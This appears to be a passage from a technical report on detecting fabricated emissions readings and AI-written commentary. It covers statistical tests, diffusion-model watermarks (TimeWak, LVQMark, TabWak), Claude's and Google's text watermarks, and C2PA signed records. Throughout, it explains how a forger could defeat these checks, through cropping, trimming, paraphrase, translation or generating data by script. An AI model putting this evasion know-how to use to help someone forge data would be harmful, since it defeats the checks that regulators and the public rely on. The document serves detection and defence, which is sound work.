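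A real inconsistency is still weak evidence of fabrication, because honest people make mistakes. An automated check of roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology, cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Chatbots also make mistakes when they describe data. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a model had the exact values of a series but wrote that it "increased steadily", although it dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. The model also put the peak in the wrong year. A mismatch in the plant's report could therefore mean that a chatbot misdescribed genuine readings.

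### How matching pairs are made

Agreement between the numbers and the text doesn't show that either is authentic. The employee's commentary matches the readings because the chatbot wrote it from the forecast. Researchers have developed more careful methods for generating training data, which a forger could copy.

Zhang (2026), in *Spectral-Aware Text-to-Time Series Generation with Billion-Scale Multimodal Meteorological Data*, describes how to produce descriptions of weather records:

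1. A language model uses analysis tools to measure the trend, sudden changes and repeating cycles in a series.
2. It links these features to weather events, such as a cold front.
3. Several models write candidate descriptions.
4. Another model compares each description with the measurements. It rejects any that give the wrong direction for a trend, put a peak at the wrong time or mention an event that the data don't show, such as heavy rain when the rainfall is zero.

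The resulting collection has about 100 million series with matching descriptions. Zhang used it to train a diffusion model that generates a weather series from a description. A forger with a similar model for emissions could write the commentary first and then generate readings to fit it.

Text and numbers can also come from the same settings, as in the CodeTS method described earlier. *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) uses a simple version, in which a program generates a series from a statistical model and the text states its trend, cycle or spikes.

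Numbers and text that match can include real events. In *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Large-Scale Multimodal Pretraining*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe the patterns in a series, then searched a news database for related stories and had GPT-4o discard any that conflicted with the patterns. A forger could use the same method to find a real coal strike or heatwave that seems to explain invented readings.

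Zhang's final check is almost the same as the investigator's test of the text's claims. A forger can run the check before filing the report and correct any mismatch, so passing the test is little evidence of honesty.

### Comparing with outside records

The forger has less control over records that other people keep. For the power plant, these might include records of coal deliveries and electricity sales, and the monitor manufacturer's service log. The commentary attributes the drop in sulphur dioxide to a change of coal, so the supplier's invoices should show that change.

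The amount of sulphur in the coal gives a rough check on the total. Sulphur doubles in mass when it burns to sulphur dioxide, so 62,000 tons of coal with 1% sulphur could produce about 1,240 tons. A reported total of 1,240 tons would be suspiciously high if the plant burned that much coal and its scrubbers should have removed most of the sulphur dioxide, or suspiciously low if it burned twice as much without scrubbers. This check can expose a false total, but not a forger who knows the coal records and scales the forecast to match. It is also little help in checking individual hours.

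Automating such comparisons is difficult. In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) collected 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and matched them to 400 time series on subjects such as health, the economy and the environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, gave the correct verdict 63.57% of the time. About 54% of the claims were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored only about ten percentage points lower.

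Choosing the right dates was one difficulty. Gemini checked a claim that Boris Johnson made in 2021 about Britain's emissions and economy. It used data up to 2019 and found support for the claim. The human annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures, and reached a different conclusion. An investigator should choose the period before looking at the result. Saving a dated copy of the outside records also helps, as *NumTrace* does with 2,163 documents, because organisations revise their figures.

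### Combining the evidence

Suppose 5% of reports like this one contain fabricated readings. A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change that estimate. It is the probability of the evidence if the readings are fabricated, divided by its probability if they are genuine.

Imagine that the test on the numbers flags 40% of fabricated reports and 10% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. This is a plausible figure for hourly data: in Hou and colleagues' electricity test, a detection rate of 3.7% at 1% false positives gives a ratio of 3.7. The text detector flags 90% of fabricated reports and 30% of honest ones, because many honest plants also use chatbots for their commentary. Its ratio is 3. If both tests flag the report and their results are independent, the ratios multiply:

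prior odds = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

new odds = 0.053 × 4 × 3 = 0.63

probability of fabrication = 0.63 / (1 + 0.63) = 39%

Two flags have raised the probability from 5% to 39%, but the readings are still more likely to be genuine than fabricated.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two results are independent among both fabricated and honest reports, and they may not be. For example, large plants might run at steadier output, which makes their readings look more like a forecast, and might also use chatbots more often. Honest reports would then trigger both tests more often than they would if the results were independent. The table shows the effect for 1,000 reports.

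| Result | Fabricated reports (50) | Honest reports (950) | Probability of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers flagged, text ignored | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Both flagged, independent results | 18 | 28.5 | 39% |
| Both flagged, twice the overlap among honest reports | 18 | 57 | 24% |

Each test has the same error rates in the last row as before, so the drop in probability from 39% to 24% comes only from the change in overlap. An investigator could estimate the real overlap by running both tests on a large set of reports known to be honest.

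Two detectors run on the same text don't provide independent evidence. Karr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 between Pangram and GPTZero scores before the text was humanised, so a second flag adds much less evidence than the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that the two agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 articles. Agreement makes an error by only one detector less likely, but both could still misclassify text in the same unusual style.

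### Machine-written prose and invented data

A text detector can be almost perfect and still provide little evidence about whether the readings are real. In Desai and colleagues' test, Gemini detected 97% of AI texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of human ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of roughly 9,700 for the claim that a machine wrote the prose. But if 30% of honest plants use a chatbot for the commentary, even a perfect text detector flags 30% of honest reports. The flag's likelihood ratio for the claim that someone invented the data therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If every plant used a chatbot, the ratio would be 1 and a flag would provide no evidence of fabrication.

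Human prose doesn't clear the data either, because a forger can write the commentary by hand.

### Detectors for paired series and text

As of December 2026, no detector or benchmark appears to exist for a time series paired with its commentary. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 61 detectors and 22 datasets, but it covers only text, images and audio. *LOKI* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of about 18,000 questions on synthetic video, images, 3D objects, text and audio, with no time series or tables.

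Other projects cover part of the problem. The table detector by Huang and colleagues comes closest because it compares a table's digits with its labels, but it doesn't analyze the surrounding prose. *THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark on fraud in scientific papers, includes questions about whether the text contradicts a figure's values or trend. Strong and Vlachos test claims against time series but assume the series are genuine.

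A benchmark for reports like the power plant's would need all four combinations of real or generated readings with human or AI-written commentary. Without real readings paired with AI-written commentary, a detector could learn to treat AI-written text as a sign of generated data. The benchmark would also need forged pairs of readings and commentary that had been checked for contradictions, since a careful forger would check for them before submitting a report.

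## Watermarks in generated time series and tables

A watermark is put into generated data deliberately, unlike the accidental traces that the detectors described so far use. In a diffusion model, it is usually embedded in the random noise from which every sample starts.

### A pattern in the starting noise

Like DIRE, a watermark detector runs the DDIM procedure backwards, but it looks for a pattern in the recovered noise instead of measuring reconstruction error:

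1. The operator draws starting noise that follows a pattern set by a secret key. Each number still comes from a normal distribution, so the noise looks ordinary to anyone without the key.
2. The generator turns this noise into a series.
3. Later, a detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the noise.
4. The detector counts how often the estimate agrees with the pattern and computes a z-score:

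z = (agreements − agreements expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

An unwatermarked series should score about 0, and exceed 3.09 only once in 1,000 tests.

Researchers first put watermarks in a diffusion model's starting noise when generating images. Tree-Ring draws rings in the Fourier transform of that noise, and Gaussian Shading fixes which parts of the noise are high or low.

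### How TimeWak works

*TimeWak*, a NeurIPS paper by Soi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), presents the first watermark for diffusion models that generate several related time series together.

If a generator runs diffusion on an autoencoder's codes, a detector has to reverse both the decoding and the diffusion, and each reversal adds errors. Leading time series generators such as Diffusion-TS work on the values themselves (in "data space"), so TimeWak puts its pattern in a grid of noise with one number for each variable at each time step. When Soi, Zhu and colleagues ran Diffusion-TS backwards, the errors differed much more between variables than between time steps. A pattern that compares variables at the same step is therefore unreliable, so TimeWak links successive steps instead.

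Suppose a plant reports three gases every hour. For the first hour, the software draws a random bit for each gas, say 1, 0, 1. For the second hour, it copies these bits in an order that the key determines, such as third, first, second, which gives 1, 1, 0. This is the "chained hashing". With the usual interval of two steps, the third hour starts again with new random bits. The software then shuffles each gas's bits over time, again according to the key. In the simplest version, a 1 becomes a random positive number and a 0 a random negative one:

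noise = Φ⁻¹((u + bit) / 2)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a normal distribution.

The detector recovers the signs of the noise, undoes the shuffling and checks whether the second hour in each pair repeats the first, so it doesn't need a record of the random bits. A 64-hour series of three gases has 32 pairs of hours for each gas, which gives 96 comparisons. Chance alone would give about 48 matches, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 70 matches would give a z-score of 4.5.

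### Approximate inversion

Ordinary DDIM inversion is inexact because each backward step requires the network's noise estimate for a state that the software hasn't computed yet, so the software uses the estimate for the current state instead. TimeWak generates series with BDIA, which computes each state from the two before it. Rearranging the BDIA equation recovers an earlier state exactly from the two that followed it.

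To start, the detector needs the last two states, x₀ and x₁, but it has only the finished series, x₀. TimeWak assumes that x₁ equals x₀. Soi, Zhu and colleagues call the result "ε-exact" and derive a bound on the error:

error in the recovered noise ≤ error in x₁ × c₁ × c₂ × … × c_{T−1}

Each factor c depends on the sampling settings and on how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input. The bound is finite but may be large. Over 249 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step would multiply the initial error by 12, and a factor of 1.05 would multiply it by almost 190,000.

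The experiments are better evidence that the method works. On 64-step series of household energy data, the z-score was 3.6 with ordinary inversion and 268 with BDIA. On brain-scan data, BDIA made little difference, with scores of 618 and 596.

### Clean scores and data quality

Soi, Zhu and colleagues tested TimeWak on five datasets, using Diffusion-TS as the generator. Context-FID in the table is the distance between real and synthetic series in a learned feature space. Lower is better for both Context-FID and the discriminative score.

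| Dataset | Variables | z-score, 64 steps | Context-FID, 24 steps: unmarked → watermarked | Discriminative score, 24 steps: unmarked → watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (share prices) | 6 | 395 | 0.258 → 0.277 | 0.120 → 0.120 |
| ETTh (electricity transformers) | 7 | 236 | 0.232 → 0.237 | 0.093 → 0.102 |
| MuJoCo (simulated movement) | 14 | 56 | 0.065 → 0.089 | 0.032 → 0.044 |
| Energy (household appliances) | 28 | 268 | 0.118 → 0.121 | 0.137 → 0.142 |
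| fMRI (brain activity) | 50 | 596 | 0.190 → 0.199 | 0.132 → 0.122 |

Most of these losses in quality are small. Forecasting models trained on watermarked series had errors between 0.4% lower and 7.8% higher than models trained on unmarked synthetic series. Watermarking distorted the correlations between variables more, raising their error from 0.086 to 0.212 on ETTh and from 1.245 to 1.977 on Energy. The paper's headline improvements over the best earlier watermark, 61.96% in Context-FID and 8.44% in correlation, each come from one dataset.

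The z-scores are so large because they describe large batches. The formula uses the average bit accuracy over n series, so the score grows with √n. A later paper that follows the same procedure gives n as 1,000, so dividing by √1,000, or about 32, gives the typical score of one series. This is 7.5 for ETTh, easily enough for detection, but only 1.8 for MuJoCo. In 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and length, one or two series were enough to detect the watermark every time at a 0.1% false positive rate.

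### LVQMark and local tokens

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Locally Tokenized Generative Model for Robust Time-Series Watermarking*, published in August 2026, blame inversion for the failures of earlier watermarks. Every recovered noise value depends on the whole series, so changing a few readings can disturb all of them. Their watermark, LVQMark, needs no inversion, but it works only with a new type of generator:

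1. An encoder turns each window of four time steps, with all its variables, into one token from a codebook of 512 to 4,096.
2. To generate a series, a transformer picks a sequence of tokens, and a decoder converts them into numbers.
3. The key divides the codebook into a green half and a red half. During generation, the software raises the scores of green tokens so that the transformer picks them more often. Word-choice watermarks for text use the same idea.
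4. The detector encodes the submitted series again and counts the green tokens.

An edit to one window can now change only the tokens that cover it. But smooth series often repeat a token, and a long run of one green token would look like a watermark even in unmarked data, so the two halves swap roles at every position. The first three tokens carry no watermark, because strongly favoring green tokens with so little context would make many series start the same way.

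The watermark's robustness depends on both short windows and a second encoder in the detector, trained to recover the original tokens from edited series. On 24-step series with part of the data blanked out, adding this encoder raised the true positive rate from 0% to 100% on Energy and from 1% to 100% on ETTh. The method is also sensitive to window length. On Stocks, increasing it from four steps to eight made the watermark undetectable even in unedited series.

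The generator's watermarked output is closer to real data than TimeWak's in most comparisons. At 64 steps, adding the watermark raised Context-FID from 0.039 to 0.068 on Stocks and from 0.096 to 0.133 on fMRI, while TimeWak scored 0.29 and 0.45. But the watermark also raised the discriminative score on fMRI from 0.163 to 0.267, making the synthetic brain data easier to recognise without the key.

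Kim and colleagues also report scores for batches of 1,000 series, which don't show how weak LVQMark's signal is in a single series. A 64-step series has 16 tokens, 13 of which count. If green and red are equally likely by chance, the test must require all 13 to be green to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%. A 24-step series has only eight tokens that count. All eight would be green by chance in one of every 256 series, so no single series of that length can pass a test with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

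On ETTh, after an edit that barely affects either method, LVQMark's batch score was 17 and TimeWak's was 195, or about 0.5 and 6.2 per series. The plant's six weeks of hourly readings would fill 15 whole windows of 64 steps, giving an expected LVQMark score of about 2, below the 3.09 threshold. For LVQMark to detect 99% of such records, each would need roughly nine months of readings.

### Offsets, cropping and inserted values

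Both papers tested three kinds of edit at two strengths, 5% and 30%. An offset adds 5% or 30% of each variable's average to all of that variable's values. An insertion replaces 5% or 30% of the points with random values between the variable's minimum and maximum. Cropping blanks out part of the data without shortening the series. In Kim and colleagues' version, a 30% crop keeps 70% of the time steps and 70% of the variables, which leaves 49% of the values.

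The table shows TimeWak's batch scores on watermarked 64-step series, from Soi, Zhu and colleagues.

| Dataset | No edit | 30% offset | 5% crop | 30% crop | 30% insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 395 | 371 | 78 | 10 | 84 |
| ETTh | 236 | 208 | 75 | 2.5 | 28 |
| MuJoCo | 56 | 52 | 49 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Energy | 268 | 192 | 4.9 | 16 | 34 |
| fMRI | 596 | 602 | 460 | 113 | 189 |

Offsets hardly affect the watermark, and it survives insertions, at least in large batches. Cropping damages it most. After a 30% crop, the score for even a large batch of ETTh or MuJoCo series falls below 3.09. On 24-step Energy series, a 5% crop lowered the score from 231 to −9.

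Kim and colleagues reran TimeWak to compare it with LVQMark on four of the datasets. At 64 steps, both methods detected every watermarked batch after 30% offsets and insertions. After 30% crops, TimeWak detected 61% of the batches on ETTh and 97% on Energy, while LVQMark detected all of them. Across all three lengths, LVQMark's detection rate never fell below 98%. Its second encoder had trained on the same offsets and insertions and on a similar kind of cropping, so these results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar edits.

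A forger with access to the generator could instead add noise to a finished series and have the model remove it. Soi, Zhu and colleagues tried this on TimeWak, adding enough noise to take the series halfway to pure noise. On 24-step Energy series, the detection score fell from 231 to 40, which is still high, while Context-FID rose from 0.121 to 5.158. The attack ruined the data without removing the watermark. However, they tested only one strength, and a weaker attack might damage the data less.

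### False alarms on unwatermarked series

A high score after editing is evidence of a watermark only if unwatermarked series score near zero after the same edit. Soi, Zhu and colleagues found that Tree-Ring's score on watermarked Stocks series rose from 0.4 to 57 after a 5% crop, and suggested that watermarks in the Fourier domain are inherently robust. Kim and colleagues added the comparison with unwatermarked series. After a 30% crop, watermarked Stocks series scored 56 and unwatermarked ones 69, so Tree-Ring was responding to the crop.

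The table shows some of the most extreme results for cropped series with no watermark. The detectors' thresholds should have allowed 0.1% false positives.

| Method | Dataset and length | Crop | Average z-score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Stocks, 64 | 30% | +69.4 | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | Energy, 24 | 30% | +65.5 | 100% |
| TimeWak | Stocks, 128 | 5% | +12.0 | 100% |
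| TimeWak | Stocks, 24 | 5% | +9.4 | 100% |
| TimeWak | Energy, 24 | 30% | +6.0 | 99% |
| TimeWak | Stocks, 64 | 30% | −4.3 | 0% |
| LVQMark | Stocks, 24 | 30% | +1.1 | 4% |

A score of −4.3 causes no false alarm, but it is still a warning sign because a score that low should almost never occur by chance. The direction of the shift depends on the method, the data and the edit, so an operator can't correct for it without knowing how someone edited the series. LVQMark's highest false-alarm rate in any test was 4%, which is far lower than the other methods' but 40 times the intended 0.1%.

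Large batches also contribute to TimeWak's false alarms. A batch score of 9.4 corresponds to a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations per series. For one 24-step series, that shift would raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Six weeks of hourly readings would fill 42 such windows, and if every window shifted equally, the rate would be about 12%. Collecting more data strengthens both the signal from a real watermark and this bias.

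The size of the problem with inserted values is less clear. A chart in Kim and colleagues' paper shows an 85% false positive rate for TimeWak on Stocks after insertion, but their tables for 30% insertions show 0%, 5% and 69% at the three lengths.

### Tables with mixed columns

Categories such as blood groups are difficult for both watermarks and diffusion models to handle. *TabWak* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by watermarking a generator that, like AutoDiff, uses an autoencoder to turn each row into a list of ordinary numbers. It puts the watermark in the starting noise from which the generator produces a new list, and the decoder then converts that list into a row.

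For each row, TabWak draws random bits for the first half of the list and copies them into the second half. For example, 1011 becomes 10111011. It then shuffles the bits in an order determined by the key and uses them to choose the signs of the noise, as TimeWak does. The detector searches for a list that decodes to the submitted row, inverts the diffusion process, undoes the shuffling and compares the two halves. It gives most weight to values far from zero because small errors are less likely to flip their signs. Each row carries its own pattern, so sorting the table or deleting rows doesn't damage the watermark in the remaining rows, although fewer rows provide less evidence.

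Zhu and colleagues report a 100% true positive rate at 0.1% false positives on tables of fewer than 300 rows, including tables with deleted columns or cells and added noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) later got less favourable results in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data*. They ran TabWak on 1,000-row tables and got average z-scores from 4.1 on Shoppers, an online shopping dataset, to 10.5 on credit-card defaults. By extrapolation, a 300-row Shoppers table would score only about 2.2, too low for reliable detection. They had an interest in the result because they were comparing TabWak with their own method, but they used TabWak's official code.

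TAB-DRW edits a finished table. It puts all the columns on a common scale, applies a Fourier transform to each row, and changes the signs of some components to match bits derived from the key. It then reverses the transformations and rounds each categorical value to the nearest valid category. On the Shoppers dataset it scored 18.2 with 1,000 rows, while a measure of how well the columns matched real data fell slightly, from 0.919 to 0.909. TAB-DRW needs no access to the generator and also works on real tables, so finding this watermark shows who processed a table but doesn't prove that its contents are synthetic.

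*MUSE* (2025) generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score under the key. This avoids inversion but requires more computation during generation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MUSE scored between 6.7 and 15.8 on 1,000 rows.

### Who can run the test

To test for TimeWak, an investigator needs the key and the trained diffusion model. The detector runs the model for 249 steps, which takes about a second per series. For TabWak, the investigator also needs the decoder. LVQMark requires only the key and the second encoder, and the test takes less than a millisecond on a graphics processor or 23 milliseconds on one processor thread. The operator could therefore give a regulator the key and encoder without handing over the generator. Publishing them would be riskier, because a forger could then keep editing a series until the watermark disappeared.

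The power-plant employee's forecasting model could not use either watermark, because TimeWak requires a diffusion model and LVQMark works only with its own generator. In principle, an operator could favour some of Chronos's number bins over others, much as LVQMark favours green tokens, but neither paper tests this.

Soi, Zhu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, set their baselines using unwatermarked output from the same generator, and neither paper reports a separate false positive rate for genuine measurements. An investigator would need to try either test on readings known to be genuine before using it on data from a real plant.

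### Everyday processing

Companies routinely process data for innocent reasons before filing it. Kim and colleagues tested two relevant changes on LVQMark. Replacing each value with the average of three neighbouring steps left detection at 100% on all four datasets. After adding random noise with a standard deviation 30% of the variable's own, detection was 100% on Energy and fMRI, 93% on ETTh and 2% on Stocks. Retraining the second encoder on noisy series fixed the problem on ETTh but not on Stocks. There are no equivalent results for TimeWak.

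Neither paper tests rounding on time series. If sulphur dioxide readings vary by 15 ppm around their daily pattern, rounding to whole numbers adds an error of about 0.3 ppm, or 2% of that variation. This is far less than the noise in the LVQMark test, so the watermark would probably survive. Coarse rounding of a nearly constant series could damage the watermark more.

Changes of unit are also untested. Multiplying a whole series by a constant should not harm detection if the detector first rescales each variable to the same range. Converting a concentration to tons is different because the multiplier is the gas flow, which changes every hour.

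Resampling hourly readings into daily averages would almost certainly remove either watermark, since a 64-hour window would shrink to fewer than three values. LVQMark survived a three-step average, but that kind of averaging keeps the original number of readings.

**Trimming** the first few readings changes the position of all the others. The cropping tests never shift readings this way. If someone removed the first four steps from a 64-step LVQMark series, every token would move by one position, the green and red halves would swap, and a watermarked series would score well below zero. A detector could try every possible starting point, but each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm, so the detector would need a stricter threshold.

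## Text watermarks and signed records of origin

Some AI providers now watermark the text their models write, so the plant's commentary could carry a watermark even if its readings do not. A file can also carry a signed record of its origin. Both methods work less well for columns of numbers than for the prose and images they were designed for.

### Counting green tokens

The simplest text watermark, the "green list" scheme, favours green tokens over red ones, as LVQMark does. Here the tokens are a language model's vocabulary, and the secret key and the preceding token determine a new green half for each choice. About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, so for a passage of T tokens

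z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 120 of 200 tokens are green, z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.8. This is just below 3.09, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. If 600 of 1,000 are green, the share is still 60%, but z rises to 6.3.

The scheme needs places where several tokens would do equally well. "Fell" can replace "declined", but a model reporting a total of 1,240 tons can't write 1,310 just to use green tokens. Suppose that 120 of the 200 tokens in the plant's commentary are digits fixed by the data. About 60 of those will be green by chance. If 60% of the other 80 tokens are green, as before, that adds 48, and the total of 108 gives a z of only 1.1.

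Leaving the digits out of the count raises z to 1.8, because they add noise but no signal. The table shows how long a passage must be for its expected score to reach 3.09.

| Type of text | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Prose with free word choice, 60% green | about 240 |
| 60% fixed digits, all tokens counted | about 1,490 |
| 60% fixed digits, digits left out | about 600 |

Even at these lengths, the detector would miss about half the watermarked passages, since half would score below the average.

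### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between likely words, and Claude's software derives that randomness from a secret key and the preceding few words. Unlike the green-list scheme, this method doesn't raise any word's score.

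The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, explains SynthID-Text as a knockout tournament. Suppose the next word after "sulphur dioxide emissions" could be "fell" (50%), "declined" (30%) or "dropped" (20%). A small tournament might go like this:

1. The software draws four entrants according to those probabilities: "fell", "declined", "fell" and "dropped".
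2. It uses the key and the preceding words to compute a random bit for each word in each round. "Fell" gets 0 and 1, "declined" gets 1 and 0, and "dropped" gets 1 and 1.
3. In the first round, the word with the higher first bit wins each match, so "declined" and "dropped" each beat "fell". The software settles any ties at random.
4. In the second round, "dropped" beats "declined" on the second bit and goes into the text.

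The winner's bits average 1, whereas the bits of a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. A detector recomputes the bits for every word in a passage and checks whether their average is too high. It needs the key but not the language model, so testing takes little compute. Raschka says a real system might use 30 or more rounds.

In a different sentence, the key might favour "fell". Over many contexts, each word therefore appears about as often as it would without a watermark, so there is good reason to expect little effect on quality. Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement contains no figures. Anthropic also cites Google DeepMind's test on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers did not differ significantly. In a separate study, raters who compared answers side by side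 also saw no difference in quality.

Like a green list, the method works poorly on fixed digits. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where no alternative is as good as "4", so the watermark has no effect. Factual passages and most computer code carry less of the watermark than other text.

A positive result means that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a manager's commentary, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. But if the manager writes an honest commentary in Spanish and Claude translates it, the whole translation carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key or no watermark.

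Watermark coverage has grown since August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and for older ones back to Claude Opus 3. The watermarks apply worldwide, in Anthropic's products and on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings.

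The public can't test text for the watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, so a regulator investigating the power plant might get access. Some companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. Neither of Anthropic's pages gives the detector's false positive rate or the length of text it needs.

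### Google's text watermark

Google has been less clear about which text it marks. In a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone replying for Google first said that text from the Gemini API, its service for software developers, had no watermark, but later confirmed that it did. According to another reply, Google doesn't publish the date each model's watermark became active.

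Google also offers less access to detection for text than for images, video and audio. The forum reply states that no public or self-service tool can check text from Gemini models that Google hosts, and that a detection service for text is still in development. Google's open-source text detector works only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* invites anyone to upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August that OpenAI's marking also focused mainly on images and audio.

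An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a commentary would have to ask each provider separately. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central service that would check a text's metadata and then pass the text to every participating provider. The chance of a false match would grow with the number of providers. If ten providers each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, about 1% of unmarked texts would get at least one false match.

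### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation may leave nothing to detect. It gives no detection rates for any of these changes, and no measurements for Claude's watermark appear to be public as of December 2026.

The green-list model gives a rough estimate of how much signal survives editing. A token keeps its signal only if it and the preceding tokens that determined its list are all unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random and each list depends on one preceding token, 0.9² or 81% of the signal remains. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, about the number Raschka gives for Claude, 0.9⁵ or 59% remains. The table applies this calculation to the 1,000-token passage that scored 6.3.

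| Tokens replaced | Expected z, one preceding token | Expected z, four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured in tests, and they assume scattered changes. If the editor rewrote only a single block making up 30% of the passage, almost 70% of the signal would remain and z would be about 4.4. A paraphrase usually changes words throughout, so it should weaken the watermark more than a block edit of the same size. Translation replaces every token, so the original watermark should disappear. If Claude does the translation, the new text will carry its own watermark.

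A watermark can also survive an edit that changes the meaning. Puccetti warns that someone can alter a marked text and make its provider appear responsible for the new content. After Claude wrote the plant's commentary, for example, an employee could change 1,240 tons to 940. The digits carried little or none of the watermark, so the text would still test positive.

### How a signed record works

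A signed record can expose that kind of change. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body that the Linux Foundation hosts. The technical specification from C2PA (2026) describes how software makes a record:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, such as which program created it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if even one byte changes. The calculation leaves out the bytes that will hold the record itself.
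3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the statements, claim and signature in the file.

According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) adds that a record can identify the parts of a file that AI modified. In principle, a record could therefore identify a six-week AI-generated forecast in the middle of a year of readings.

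To verify the file, a program recomputes its hash, compares it with the signed one and checks the signature. If someone has changed a reading from 214 to 204, the hashes don't match. That person can't update the hash and re-sign the record without the signer's private key, but can replace the record with one signed with a different key.

A check must therefore also establish who signed the record. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" records, which are intact, from "trusted" ones, whose signer is also on C2PA's list. A forger could sign a forecast with a homemade certificate and get a valid record that isn't trusted. Even a trusted record may contain a false statement, because the standard's principles limit verification to checking whether the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with.

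C2PA's trust programme is still small. Its assessment began in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, calls it promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Emissions reports that determine how many tradable allowances a company needs seem close enough to financial disclosures for the warning to apply.

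Records are also easy to lose by accident. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and C2PA warns that some software strips metadata, including the record, when it exports a file. Copying figures from a signed report into an email also loses the record. When a checker finds no record, the file may never have had one or may have lost it.

C2PA's remedy is to combine the record with a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the content and used to look up the record in a database. Its guidance describes fingerprints for images, video and audio, but not for tables of readings. An ordinary hash could also be used to look up a data file's record, but only if every byte of the file stayed the same. Opening the file in a spreadsheet program and saving it again might change the date format and prevent a match.

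### Spreadsheets and CSV files

According to C2PA's guidance, version 2.4 of the standard covers PDFs and common Office formats, but software support for data files lags behind. *Credentio*, a code library that Google hosts but doesn't officially support, can validate records in Excel's .xlsx files, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats*, which covers a widely used open-source toolkit, includes no spreadsheet format.

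| Software | Excel (.xlsx) | PDF | CSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credentio* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content Authenticity Initiative toolkit | No | Read only | No |

CSV (comma-separated values), a common format for sensor data, is plain text with one row per line, so it has no separate place for metadata. Saving a signed spreadsheet as CSV writes out the cell values and drops the signed record of origin.

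The standard has ways to sign plain text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes one that adds the record to the end of the text as invisible characters. Encypher, which sells related services, states that the method works on any text in the common UTF-8 encoding, which should include CSV. But a program reading the file might treat the last number as text because the invisible characters are attached to it, or read those characters as an extra row. Another method puts the record in a comment. *c2pa_structured_text*, a library for this method, describes it as suitable for formats that support comments or an opening block of settings, but CSV has no standard syntax for either.

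Keeping a CSV file's record in a separate file or database is probably safer. C2PA allows this for formats that can't hold a record, but the CSV file and its record can then become separated.

### When a program generates the numbers

Suppose that instead of using a forecasting model, the employee asks Claude to write a Python program, like those in CodeTS, that simulates six weeks of sulphur dioxide readings. Claude's watermark might be detectable in the program's comments, where the wording can vary freely, but the code itself would contain little of it.

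The employee then runs the program on an office computer. The values come from a formula and a random number generator, so Claude's software doesn't choose them and can't watermark them. Python writes them to a CSV file without a Content Credential, so the data is unmarked even though Claude and Python both worked as intended.

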